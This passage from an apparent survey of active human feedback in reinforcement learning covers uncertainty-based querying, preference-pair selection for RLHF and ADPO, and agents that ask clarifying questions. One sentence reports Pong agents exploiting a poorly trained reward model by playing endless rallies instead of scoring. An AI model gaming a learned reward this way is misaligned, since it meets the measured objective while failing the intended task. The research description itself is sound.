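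Repeating a question can also show how accurate the teachers are. If one teacher prefers the better item 90% of the time and another 70% of the time on the same comparison, the first has a β about 2.6 times as high. Freedman and colleagues tested this with simulated teachers whose accuracies were 0.01 and 1, and reported a mean squared error of 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. That is small enough to tell a good teacher from a useless one, but too large to rank two similar teachers.

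When the agent has a fixed query budget, repeating a question leaves it one fewer query for a different question. Suppose the agent faces the earlier choice between an uncertain action and a sure 0.6 points in ten separate states, and can request ten labels in total. The table shows the expected gain if it then visits each state once, without deducting anything for the labels.

| Teacher's reliability | One label in each of ten states | Two labels in each of five states |
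|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.12 |

The agent should spread its questions across different examples when its teachers are reliable. If they are unreliable, a single label never changes its decision, so it has to ask some questions more than once to gain anything.

Recent work on labelling also favours spreading labels across items when each label is reasonably informative. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used three collections of conversations in which several people had labelled the emotions. The second extra label on an item improved a forecast of the panel's labels only about a third as much as the first. In all 15 simulated budgets, spreading the labels evenly over items worked better than concentrating them, and the difference was significant in 14. The paper warns that this is not a universal rule. *Minority Reports* (2025) instead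 chooses how many times to label each item, and cancels assignments that are likely to turn out badly.

Evaluating a finished system can require many more people per item than teaching it. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounts for the fact that the same raters judge many items, so one person's habits can affect a large part of the results. With this correction, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 in one dataset and from 9 to 20 in another.

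## Asking when the agent never sees the same state twice

The label counts in the Advise formula are useful only if states recur. The sorting robot had to track only 36 arrangements of cups, but an arm with six joints, each measured to the nearest degree over half a turn, has about 3.4 × 10^13 positions. Camera images vary even more. The feedback difference Δ is therefore 0 in almost every state, so the agent can't use it to decide when to ask. The agent instead needs a model that predicts, from labels in similar states, how the teacher would judge an action in a new one. The model must also estimate how uncertain its predictions are, so the agent can ask about states where they are little more than guesses.

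### From counting labels to predicting them

Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, replaced the count with a neural network. For each action, the network outputs a probability y that the action is good in the current state. Training reduces this loss for every "right" label:

−log( y × C + (1 − y) × (1 − C) )

For a "wrong" label, C and 1 − C swap. At C = 0.9, the loss from one label never exceeds 2.3, however far the network's prediction is from the label. The usual loss for such networks has no upper limit, so one mistaken label can outweigh many correct ones from similar states.

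But y doesn't show how much evidence the agent has. After one "right" label at C = 0.9, the Advise formula gives 0.9, while the network's loss is lowest at y = 1. In states far from any labeled one, y could take any value. Wei and colleagues therefore gave the network several output branches, called heads, that share their early layers and all predict the same thing. The heads tend to agree on states like those in their training data and disagree on others.

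Wei and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm with two joints. A program labelled one action in ten for the first 10,000 steps, or about 1,000 actions. When 75% of the labels were correct, the best of ten settings gave an area under the learning curve 15% larger than learning without a teacher. At 60%, the gain was 6% and not statistically significant. The agent did not choose which actions the program labelled, and Wei and colleagues left active requests for feedback to future work.

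### Asking where corrections are sparse

*Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (Wout, Scholten and colleagues, 2019) introduces Gaussian Process Coach, a method in which the agent does choose when to ask for feedback. The teacher corrects the agent's actions instead of judging them, for example by signaling "more" or "less" after the agent pushes with a certain strength. The method extends an earlier one called COACH, which shares only its name with the COACH of MacGlashan and colleagues.

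A Gaussian process predicts a value at any point and gives a variance for its prediction. It assumes that nearby points have similar values, and a length-scale l sets how near they must be. If the variance is 1 before any feedback and the noise in each correction has variance n, then one correction at distance d reduces the variance to

1 − e^(−d²/l²) / (1 + n)

The table shows the result for n = 0.1.

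| Distance from the only correction | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| half a length-scale | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| one length-scale | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| two length-scales | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Two length-scales away, the agent is almost as unsure as if nobody had ever corrected it.

Wout and colleagues use one Gaussian process for the policy and another to predict the teacher's corrections. The second takes both the state and the action as input, because a teacher who says "more" doesn't specify how much, so the agent may need several corrections in one state. At each step, the agent asks for feedback with a probability equal to a small minimum plus a multiple of the standard deviation of the predicted correction. When the teacher gives a correction, the agent changes its action by an amount that also grows with its uncertainty, so the changes get smaller as it learns.

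### When corrections contradict one another

The variance depends on the positions of past corrections but not on their content, so a "more" and a "less" at the same point reduce it exactly as much as two "mores". Inconsistent corrections affect the agent's requests for feedback only by changing which actions it tries next.

Suppose each correction shifts the action by one length-scale while the state stays the same. After two "mores", the agent's action is two length-scales from where it began, and the standard deviation there is 0.78. After a "more" and a "less", the agent is back at its first action, which the teacher has already corrected, and the standard deviation is 0.29. Ignoring the minimum rate, the agent asks more than two and a half times as often in the first case.

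When a teacher's corrections alternate, Gaussian Process Coach becomes more certain and asks less. Wout and colleagues intend this, because they interpret alternating corrections as a sign that the teacher has moved on to fine adjustments, and they want the agent to form a rough policy for all states before it refines any part. But corrections can also alternate because the teacher is confused or wrong. Under the Advise formula, by contrast, equal numbers of labels for and against an action leave the agent as unsure as it was without labels.

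Wout and colleagues tested the requests for feedback on a cart that balances a pole, with a simulated teacher who was wrong 10% of the time. The agent that asked when it was unsure learned faster than one that received corrections at the same average rate per episode regardless of its uncertainty. Four people also taught agents with Gaussian Process Coach, but they list testing the requests with people as future work.

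In *Knowledge- and ambiguity-aware robot learning from corrective and evaluative feedback* (2023), Celemin and Kober, two members of the same team, had the robot ask about contradictions too. Their system, ICREATe, alerts the teacher when the heads of its network disagree, which suggests an unfamiliar state, or when a separate branch predicts that the policy will fail to reproduce the teacher's past feedback. If the teacher has demonstrated two different actions in one state, the policy can match at most one of them, so more training can't remove the conflict.

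Celemin and Kober class such conflicts as uncertainty that more data can't reduce. This is true if two actions are equally good. A teacher who steers left around an obstacle half the time and right the other half will never resolve the conflict, and the robot may keep asking. But if the conflict comes from mistakes, more labels from a teacher who is usually right will resolve it.

In simulations where 40% of the teacher's interventions were wrong, ICREATe learned faster than other methods. A user study found that its components improved the teaching experience and made learning more efficient. ICREATe also treats silence as approval if the robot has been signalling doubt for more than about 1.3 seconds and the teacher doesn't step in. Teachers can switch this feature off when they are busy or don't know the answer.

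### Asking when predictions disagree

Gaussian Process Coach asks about the teacher's next correction. An agent that also learns from rewards can instead ask where its own Q-values are uncertain, as *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* proposed in 2018. Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, developed this into Requesting Confidence-Moderated Policy advice, or RCMP. Their network has h heads, and each head i gives its own estimate Q_i(s,a). The epistemic uncertainty in a state is the variance across the heads, averaged over the actions:

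μ(s) = average over all actions a of Var( Q_1(s,a), …, Q_h(s,a) )

The heads start from different random weights and can train on different random parts of the agent's experience. As they learn, their estimates move towards the true values and so towards one another. If μ(s) is above a threshold and some of the query budget is left, the agent asks a demonstrator what to do and takes the suggested action. It then learns from the result as usual instead of simply copying the demonstrator, so it can end up with a better policy than the demonstrator's.

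The variance threshold for the first test, a grid with holes, was 0.11, which is a standard deviation of about a third of a point. The agent gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for falling into a hole. The threshold depends on this scale, because multiplying every reward by 10 would make the variances 100 times as large.

Averaging the variance over actions can also hide an important disagreement. Suppose the heads agree about three of four actions but disagree about the fourth, with a variance of 0.4, because some predict a shortcut and others a fall. The average is 0.1, so the agent doesn't ask. Conversely, it may ask because the heads disagree about three bad actions, even though they all agree on the best one.

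Da Silva and colleagues compared RCMP with no advice, advice at random moments and importance advising. In importance advising, the demonstrator watches every step and gives advice when the gap between its best and worst Q-values is large. On the grid, each agent had 1,000 episodes and could receive at most 700 steps of advice. RCMP did as well as importance advising and better than the other two. It stopped asking before it had used all 700 steps, while the other advised agents used them all.

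In the video game Pong, RCMP did better than all three alternatives and again used less advice. The improvement appeared only after about a million of the three million training steps, because the agent had to learn a whole sequence of moves before its score rose. The evidence is weaker here, with 20 runs and charts that show 60% confidence intervals. In both tests, the demonstrator was a program rather than a person, so fatigue could not affect its answers.

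The number of heads also affects the uncertainty estimate. On the grid, uncertainty spiked suddenly in new situations when the agent had two heads, but fell smoothly when it had 100. Each head adds parameters to train, however. Da Silva and colleagues chose five.

### Advice instead of a verdict

RCMP asks for advice before the agent acts, and the person answers with an action to take, whereas "right" or "wrong" labels come after the agent has acted. Suppose that one of six actions is right and the agent has no idea which. With labels from a perfect teacher, it needs 3.3 labels on average to find the right action, and it may take five wrong ones first. With advice, it needs only one answer. A correction such as "more" gives less information than advice but more than a "wrong" label, because it rules out every action on one side of the one the agent took.

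Advice also requires more from the teacher than verdicts do. *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance* (2021) suggests that advice may be particularly useful when the agent has many possible actions, while verdicts may be preferable when the teacher can't make fast, low-level decisions. For example, someone who couldn't steer a racing drone may still see that it turned too late.

In *Asking for Help with a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Vandenhof, 2020), the agent can query its teacher in any state at a fixed cost, and it treats the query as one more action. The teacher gives advice, whereas Krueger and colleagues' agent incurred a cost to learn the reward for what it had just done. Vandenhof's selection rule, VOE/Q, uses the value of information to compare querying with each ordinary action, taking the query cost into account. It works with deep Q-learning, so it doesn't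 need a table of states. In a maze and in the Atari game Freeway, VOE/Q outperformed the methods that Vandenhof compared it with, and access to the teacher brought more total reward than reinforcement learning alone.

An agent can also learn by trial and error when advice is worth asking for, but this takes many requests. In *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Singi, He and colleagues (2023) trained agents that were penalized for each call to an expert. In grids where the agent could see its exact position, each agent made about 70,000 calls during training, which is more than any person would answer.

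Their own method, HULA, makes no calls until training is over. While it learns alone, the agent estimates both its expected return and the expected square of its return, which together give the variance:

Var(R) = E[R²] − (E[R])²

After training, the agent calls the expert wherever this variance is above a threshold. Unlike the disagreement between heads, the variance includes randomness in the environment. In one test, the floor was slippery and the agent often moved in a random direction, but the expert never slipped. Calling for help beside a trap was therefore sensible even for an agent that had nothing left to learn.

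With the same number of calls to the expert, HULA and the penalty-trained agents did about equally well on a map with traps. On a map with a risky shortcut, the penalty-trained agents did better because they had learned to head for places where they would call the expert. HULA avoided those places because it planned its route as if no help would come. On a third map, the agent could see only the 5 × 5 block of squares around it and sometimes couldn't tell where it was. HULA did better on this map when it could make between two and eight calls.

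### When a confident agent is wrong

When the heads of a network agree, their estimates have settled, but possibly on the wrong values. *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2020) points out that if the teacher arrives late, an agent that has been learning alone may already have a poor policy and low uncertainty in the states it visits most. It then doesn't ask for advice in those states, where advice could help most.

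Their remedy measures how different a state is from those where the teacher has given advice, regardless of what the agent has learned by itself. It uses two networks with random starting weights. One never changes, and the other learns to copy its outputs, but only in states where the teacher has given advice. The copying error is therefore large in states unlike those, and the agent is more likely to ask when the error is larger. The drawback, as with the sorting robot, is that the agent may ask about states it has already mastered by itself.

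Ilhan and colleagues tested a teacher who arrived after 25,000 of 100,000 steps in a small grid, and they report significant advantages for their method in such cases. They also ran simplified Atari games with the teacher present from the start. The table gives the final scores for two of these games, with a budget of 50,000 requests over 1.5 million steps.

| When the agent asked | Asterix | Breakout |
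|---|---|---|
| never | 11.3 | 54.1 |
| at random | 16.0 | 86.8 |
| at every step until the budget ran out | 23.7 | 59.8 |
| when its Q-values were uncertain | 21.7 | 86.7 |
| when the state was new to the teacher's advice | 24.3 | 97.2 |

Asking when uncertain was no better than asking at random in Breakout, and no better than using the whole feedback budget at the start in Asterix. But each of those simple schedules did badly in the other game, and a designer can't know in advance which game a new task will resemble.

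Heads can also agree by accident in a state that none of them was trained on, because they share layers and training data. Celemin and Kober try to prevent this by giving the heads different depths, widths, training batches and starting weights, but these measures don't guarantee disagreement. A Gaussian process is safer here because its variance always rises far from the data. It can still be overconfident if its length-scale is too long, because it then treats states that need different actions as similar.

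Most systems of this kind used ensembles (groups of networks or heads), with little comparison to other methods. Nuttall (2022) compared ensembles with two other ways of deciding when to ask for advice: Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network several times with random parts switched off, and a variance network, which learns to predict its own error.

### Asking when learning stalls

A trigger based on progress doesn't need an estimate of uncertainty. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, introduced SPARQ, in which the agent tracks its average return or its distance from the goal. It asks only if all three of these conditions hold:

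- some of the query budget is left,
- the waiting period since the last request is over, and
- performance has dropped by more than a set amount, or hasn't improved for P steps.

The teacher's action then replaces the agent's own. The agent's reward also includes a feedback signal, minus a query penalty of c. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H recommend setting P to between one and two times the length of a typical episode, and adjusting the waiting period until the average number of requests matches the budget.

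SPARQ was tested on a simulated robot arm that picks up a cube from a random place on a tabletop. The arm receives the cube's two coordinates and chooses two coordinates to reach for. A program acted as the teacher. The table shows the results after 50,000 steps, with c = 0.05.

| When the arm asked | Success | Share of budget used | Requests per success | Return after query costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
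| never | 61% | 0% | 0 | 91.1 |
| at random | 100% | 12.6% | 0.63 | 196.6 |
| when progress stalled (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% | 0.66 | 192.4 |
| at every step | 100% | 26.6% | 1.33 | 198.4 |

SPARQ matched the success of constant asking with half the requests, the result highlighted in the abstract. But random asking also matched it, with slightly fewer requests than SPARQ and a higher return, so SPARQ would not come out ahead of random asking in this table whatever the penalty per request. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H attribute random asking's good performance to the deliberately simple task, in which help was about equally useful at many moments. They see SPARQ's steadier rate of requests as its advantage. They have yet to repeat the experiment with several random seeds, so the small differences may be due to chance.

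The task was also too short to test the timing of requests. An arm that asked at every step made 1.33 requests per success and always succeeded, so a typical episode lasted only one or two steps. The budget never limited requests, since even asking at every step used little more than a quarter of it.

The rule also seems to have a weakness, since SPARQ asked at about half of all steps although the arm had learned the task. Once an agent succeeds every time, its performance can hardly improve, so "no improvement for P steps" is true from then on. The waiting period alone then determines how often the agent asks, as in AMPS Interval, the fixed-schedule comparison for the sorting robot. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H suggest stopping all requests once the success rate has stayed above a threshold for some time.

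A fall in performance can reveal a bad policy that the agent's heads have all converged on, which an uncertainty trigger would miss. But the agent has to do badly first, and its recent average doesn't show which state caused the trouble, so it may ask for advice in a state it handles well because it failed somewhere else a few episodes earlier. An uncertainty trigger can identify the state before anything goes wrong, if the uncertainty estimate is accurate. An agent could use both signals by lowering its uncertainty threshold when progress stalls, but neither RCMP nor SPARQ does this.

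Waiting for performance to fall before asking for help is no use if a mistake is irreversible. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025), in *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, study agents that ask for help to avoid such mistakes. They prove that, in their setting, any algorithm that avoids irreversible mistakes also achieves high reward in any Markov decision process. Its regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so its average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Earlier guarantees mostly assumed that the agent could recover from every mistake.

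## Choosing which pairs of outputs people should compare

Labeling an output "right" or "wrong" works less well for a chatbot's answer or a robot's backflip than for an action that is plainly one or the other, because many answers or backflips are acceptable and some are better than others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people therefore usually judge which of two outputs is better. A language model can produce far more pairs than people could ever compare, so something has to select the pairs worth a person's time.

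### From comparisons to rewards

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that neural networks could learn complex tasks in this way. Their agent sends a person pairs of video clips of its own behaviour, each one or two seconds long. It fits a reward model to the answers and at the same time learns a policy that earns as much predicted reward as possible. If R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards of the two clips, summed over all their steps, the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

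Pr(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

When the reward model gives two outputs the same score, it predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer either one. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring output a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it a 95% chance. These probabilities come from the formula that Freedman and colleagues used for their teachers, with β = 1. Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit people's answers as well as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so their predictions never go above 95%.

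The contractors took three to five seconds to make each comparison. On a set of simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. The agents had more trouble with Atari games, even with 5,500 comparisons. A simulated robot learned to do backflips, a task with no reward function, from 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

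### Asking where reward models disagree

To choose the pairs, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the answers people had given so far. They drew ten times as many pairs as they needed, had each model predict which output a person would prefer, and sent people the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most.

Suppose the three models all give the first clip a 50% chance of being preferred in one pair, but give it 10%, 50% and 90% in another. The average is 50% both times. In the first pair, every model predicts that a person is about equally likely to choose either clip, so the answer will teach the agent little. In the second, the models make different predictions from similar data, so an answer would help show which of them is more accurate.

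Christiano and colleagues compared this rule with random selection, using a simulated teacher, and got mixed results, with worse performance in some tasks. They call the rule a crude approximation and write that the agent should ideally use the value of information, as Krueger and colleagues had proposed.

The timing of the requests had a clearer effect. When the agents received all their comparisons at the start of training, they learned poorly, because the reward model had been trained only on early, clumsy behaviour. In Pong, some of these agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they played very long rallies. Christiano and colleagues therefore spread the requests over the whole of training but made them less frequent over time, about halving the rate each time the number of steps doubled.

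### Measuring what earlier comparisons have covered

Ji, He and Gu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, propose a rule that needs only one model, and they prove a limit on how many requests it makes. They describe each output y for a prompt x by a list of d numbers, its features φ(x,y). The reward is a weighted sum of these features, with weights that the agent doesn't know. A comparison can only provide information about how the two outputs differ, which is their feature difference:

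z = φ(x,y₁) − φ(x,y₂)

(This is a list of numbers, and has nothing to do with the feedback difference Δ.) The agent records its past requests in a matrix V:

V = λI + the sum of z zᵀ over all pairs that people have compared

Here I is the identity matrix, λ is a positive number set by the designer, and z zᵀ is a table whose entry in row i and column j is zᵢ × zⱼ. The agent's uncertainty about a new pair is

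u(z) = √( zᵀ V⁻¹ z )

and it asks for a comparison only if u is above a threshold Γ.

In an invented example with two features, accuracy and brevity, λ = 1 and Γ = 0.5. At the start, V is the identity matrix and u is the length of z. A person then compares three pairs in which the first answer is one point more accurate and equally brief, so z = (1, 0). Each comparison adds 1 to the top left entry of V, so the three together raise it from 1 to 4, and the other entries stay the same. The table shows how uncertain the agent is about four kinds of pair as the comparisons accumulate.

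| Feature difference z (accuracy, brevity) | No comparisons | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| (0, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After three comparisons, the agent skips any further pair that differs only in accuracy. It also skips the pair in the second row, which nobody has compared, because those two answers differ in nearly the same way. It still asks about brevity. If it next asks about the pair in the third row, which differs in both features, its uncertainty about a pure difference in brevity falls from 1 to 0.79. The agent never asks about pairs of very similar answers. For z = (0.4, 0), u is 0.4 from the start, because a person's choice between two nearly identical answers reveals little.

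People's answers do not appear in V, so contradictory answers reduce the uncertainty exactly as much as consistent ones. The same is true of the Gaussian process in the previous section.

### A limit on the number of requests

The agent must eventually stop asking. A comparison of a pair with uncertainty u multiplies the determinant of V by 1 + u², and the agent only asks when u is above Γ, so n requests multiply it by at least (1 + Γ²)^n. But if no feature difference is longer than L, n comparisons can multiply it by at most (1 + nL²/(dλ))^d. In the example, with L = 1, this means that

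1.25^n ≤ (1 + n/2)²

This holds only up to n = 22, so the agent will never make more than 22 requests, however many pairs it sees.

The agent also has to choose good outputs when it doesn't ask. Let g be the reward gap, the smallest difference in reward, across all prompts, between a best output and one that isn't. Ji and colleagues set Γ in proportion to g/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors. When the agent skips a request, the output it picks is then less than g below the best. Any output that isn't the best is at least g below it, so the agent must have picked one of the best.

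With high probability, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of requests is at most proportional to d²/g² and the regret is at most proportional to d²/g. Because g is fixed in advance, neither grows with the number of prompts, unlike the worst-case regret of Krueger and colleagues' agents.

The proof also assumes that the reward is exactly a weighted sum of features the agent already knows, with limits on the size of the features and weights. People's choices must respond to differences in reward at or above some minimum rate, and the prompts must come independently from one distribution. The designer also has to know g to set the threshold. Ji and colleagues suggest trying several values if g is unknown, but with real people each trial could use up labels.

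The limit is also very high in practice. In one dataset that Ji and colleagues used, the smallest difference in quality was 0.5 on a ten-point scale, or 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. With g = 0.05 and only 100 features, d²/g² is 4 million, far more than the roughly 62,000 pairs in the dataset. So the proof shows that the requests will end, but not that a language model needs few of them.

### A language model that labels its own pairs

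For language models, Ji and colleagues changed the rule. They started from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The reward of an answer is calculated from the model's own probabilities:

r(x,y) = β × log( probability of y now / probability of y before preference training )

where β is a scale set by the designer. In the active version, ADPO, the model's confidence about a pair is the absolute difference between the two rewards. In the main experiment, the model asked for a label if this was 1.3 or less, which means that it gave neither answer more than a 79% chance of being preferred. Above 1.3, it used its own prediction as the label. Such a prediction is called a pseudo-label.

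Unlike u, this confidence is the size of the predicted difference between two answers' rewards. If the answers are equally good, that difference stays near 0 however many similar pairs people have compared, so ADPO keeps requesting comparisons. For an unfamiliar kind of pair, the model may predict a large difference for no good reason, and ADPO then skips the request. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not cover ADPO.

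They tested it on two models with about 7 billion parameters, Zephyr-Beta and Zephyr-Gemma. The datasets were already fully labeled, so a request only revealed a stored label. The table gives the average score on three tests of reasoning and truthfulness (ARC, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag) and the score on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades answers to 80 open-ended questions.

| Model and method | Labels used | Average of three tests | MT-Bench |
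|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-Beta, DPO | 62,000 | 62.80 | 7.41 |
| Zephyr-Beta, ADPO | 16,000 | 65.88 | 7.20 |
| Zephyr-Beta, ADPO without pseudo-labels | 34,000 | 62.90 | not reported |
| Zephyr-Gemma, DPO | 6,751 | 64.67 | 5.72 |
| Zephyr-Gemma, ADPO | 3,652 | 67.24 | 6.51 |

With Zephyr-Beta, ADPO scored three points higher than DPO on the three tests using about a quarter of the labels, but did slightly worse on MT-Bench. TruthfulQA accounts for about three quarters of the gain.

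The gain in score came almost entirely from the pseudo-labels. When Ji and colleagues dropped the pairs the model was confident about, instead of having the model label them, its average was 62.90, practically the same as DPO's. The gain is surprising because only 76% of the 43,904 labels the model had produced by late in training matched the stored ones. If its probabilities had been accurate, at least 79% would have matched, so the model was somewhat overconfident. When Ji and colleagues raised the threshold and the model used more stored labels, its scores fell back towards DPO's.

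Selecting pairs may still have saved labels, since the version without pseudo-labels matched DPO with 34,000 labels instead of 62,000. But DPO's scores had almost stopped rising after 15,000 to 30,000 labels, depending on the test, so a developer who stopped labelling halfway would have saved about as many.

A fairer test would compare methods at similar label counts, and the first version of the paper comes close to doing this. In that version, Ji and colleagues (2024) used six tests and updated only a small set of added weights. They also scored a DPO model partway through training.

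| Method | Labels used | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, partway through training | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| ADPO without pseudo-labels | 38,000 | 58.46 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |

Choosing pairs by the model's confidence did not by itself give better results here than taking them as they came, though the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The pseudo-labels also did some harm in this version. ADPO beat DPO on ARC, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag, the three tests in the final version's main results, but did worse on the other three, which included school mathematics and general knowledge. With a lower threshold and only 16,000 labels, the mathematics score fell to 20.4, down from 27.9 before any preference training. Ji and colleagues suggest that overfitting and unstable training caused the lower scores. They retrained all the weights for the final version, so its scores on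 these three tests may have changed by different amounts.

In the final version, two rival methods for choosing pairs averaged 62.9 and 63.3 on the three tests when used to train Zephyr-Beta with 28,000 to 30,000 labels. These averages were close to DPO's 62.8, and both methods scored lower than DPO on MT-Bench. With Zephyr-Gemma, both did better than DPO on both measures, so the benefit of a method depends on the model and the data.

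### Why choosing sometimes makes no difference

Across a wider range of tasks, Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that rules based on uncertainty often seem to work better than random selection. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* gives a theoretical argument against choosing prompts uniformly at random when the label budget is small. Both conclusions are consistent with the weak results above, because the benefit over random selection depends heavily on the pool of pairs.

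In the example with accuracy and brevity, the agent needs three comparisons of each kind before it stops asking. If half the pairs in the pool differ only in accuracy and half only in brevity, random selection takes about eight labels on average to collect three of each, while the agent that uses V takes six. If only one pair in 20 differs in brevity, random selection takes about 60 labels, and most of them are accuracy comparisons the agent no longer needs. The agent that uses V still takes six. It has to search about 60 pairs to find the rare ones, but the search takes up no one's time. Selection should therefore help most with a large, repetitive pool, and least with a small dataset that someone has already chosen for variety.

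Choosing the queries that most improve the reward model overall does not necessarily improve the policy, as Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. For example, a walking robot that no longer falls over gains little from a precise estimate of how bad it is to lie on its back. Yet the reward models may disagree most about this behaviour, because the robot rarely shows it. This could explain why selecting queries by disagreement did worse than random selection in some of Christiano and colleagues' tasks.

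Pairs can also duplicate one another when the agent sends out a whole batch at once. If the reward models disagree about one pair, they probably disagree about many similar ones, and all of them may end up in the same batch. Because the matrix V doesn't depend on people's answers, the agent could avoid this by adding each pair to V as soon as it chooses it, so that similar pairs rank lower when it chooses the rest of the batch.

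*DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems in robot tasks. The method favours pairs that resemble the current policy's behaviour, measures the epistemic uncertainty about each pair, and uses clustering to keep the selected pairs different. In simulated walking and object-handling tasks, Feng and colleagues report that it can do better than earlier methods with the same number of requests, even when teachers sometimes answer irrationally. Because the budgets were equal, this result is better evidence that selection helps than one in which a method stops early and matches a baseline whose scores have levelled off.

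As in crowd labelling, people may struggle to compare the pairs that the agent selects. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) suggests a stronger language model as another source of answers.

### Telling people what a question is about

People may answer badly because they don't know what to look at. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a person first shows a robot arm how to carry a mug of coffee, keeping it away from a laptop but paying little attention to how close it comes to people. The robot should then ask about the distance to people, and it helps if the person knows that the question is about that distance.

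The method first sorts the task's features into three groups. An earlier method detects which features the demonstrations made clear and which they left unclear, and a language model labels some as irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple on the table. The robot keeps what it learned about the clear features and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It discards what it inferred from the demonstrations about the unclear features and treats every possible weight for them as equally likely.

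The robot then asks the person to choose between two movements. It picks the pair for which the person's choice should most reduce its uncertainty about the weights. Nearly all of that uncertainty is now about the unclear features, so the robot automatically picks movements that differ in those features.

The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to concentrate on it. Suppose distance from people and distance from the laptop each have a weight of 1, and movement A scores 1 point higher than movement B on distance from people but 2 points lower on distance from the laptop. A person who considers both features will choose A only 27% of the time, while someone who considers only the distance from people will choose it 73% of the time. The explanation makes the person's answer direct evidence about the feature the robot needs to learn.

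Merker and colleagues tested the robot in simulation, without explanations, against a standard active learner that kept everything the demonstrations had implied. They measured the true reward of the movements each robot rated highest. The advantage of up to 30.8% reported in the abstract occurred after four questions in one of 20 settings. Across all 20, the advantage averaged 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. Much of the advantage seems to have come from discarding misleading beliefs, which changes both what the robot asks and what it believes before the first answer.

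In the simulation, when only one feature was unclear, explanations helped for the first few questions, but then performance declined. If people look only at their distance from the mug, their answers can't show how to balance that distance against the distance from the laptop. The method also limits the total size of the weights, so as the weight for people grew, the others shrank.

Twelve people then answered ten questions in each of two coffee-carrying tasks under four conditions, with and without the corrected beliefs and with and without explanations. Both changes significantly improved what the robot learned, and they worked better together than their separate effects would predict. Explanations may have helped people more than the simulated teacher because people can overlook some features, while the simulated teacher always considered all of them. Explanations also made the questions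 easier to answer and reduced the reported workload.

This study did not test what happens when the robot misjudges which features are unclear, because the robot received the correct list. In the simulation, such mistakes made the robot discard something it had already learned correctly and use some of its questions to relearn it.

Participants did not significantly prefer the conditions with explanations. One was unsure how much priority to give the feature the robot named, and another liked balancing the features without guidance. Explanations also create a new problem if someone keeps balancing the features anyway, because the robot will interpret every answer as if it were about the named feature alone. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the explanation to more features as the robot's uncertainty falls, but they have not yet tested when to do this or whether changing the instructions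 midway would confuse people.

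## Language-model agents that weigh a question against its cost

A request such as "book a flight to London" leaves out the budget, the departure time and how many stops the traveller will accept. A language-model agent, which uses a language model to choose its actions on a website or with a robot arm, often has to act on such a request or ask about it. Most of its questions are about missing instructions, and only some are about feedback, meaning that the agent remembers what a person told it during earlier tasks and has to decide whether that is enough for the new one.

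### Remembering what a person prefers

Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, describe an agent that remembers feedback as short notes in ordinary language, such as "Kate's favorite snack is energy bar". It keeps separate notes for each user and handles a request in four steps:

1. It retrieves the notes most relevant to the request.
2. If the request is ambiguous and no note settles it, the agent asks one question and stores the answer.
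3. It acts.
4. If the user objects, the agent turns the correction into a note. The new note replaces an old one if the two are similar enough, and otherwise joins the list.

In one illustration, the agent asks Kate for her favourite drink and learns that it is Coke. The next day it brings Coke again, but Kate is sleepy, and she prefers tea when sleepy. On the third day it brings tea, but by then she has switched to coffee. The agent didn't ask on the second or third day because it already had a note that seemed to answer the question.

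A prompt requires the agent to ask a question if a request depends on personal taste and the agent has nothing relevant in memory. There is no query cost, but the agent can ask only one question per task.

Liang and colleagues prove that an agent needs both questions and corrections. They call a task ambiguous if the best guess, given everything the agent knows, has at least a fixed probability ε of being wrong. If a share γ of T tasks is ambiguous, an agent that never asks makes at least ε × γ × T errors on average. With 200 tasks, γ = 0.3 and ε = 0.5, that is 30 errors. If every question has m possible answers and each answer divides the remaining probability of error by m, asking k questions per ambiguous task leaves at most γ × T / m^k errors. In this example, one question with four possible answers would leave at most 15 errors, and two such questions would leave fewer than four.

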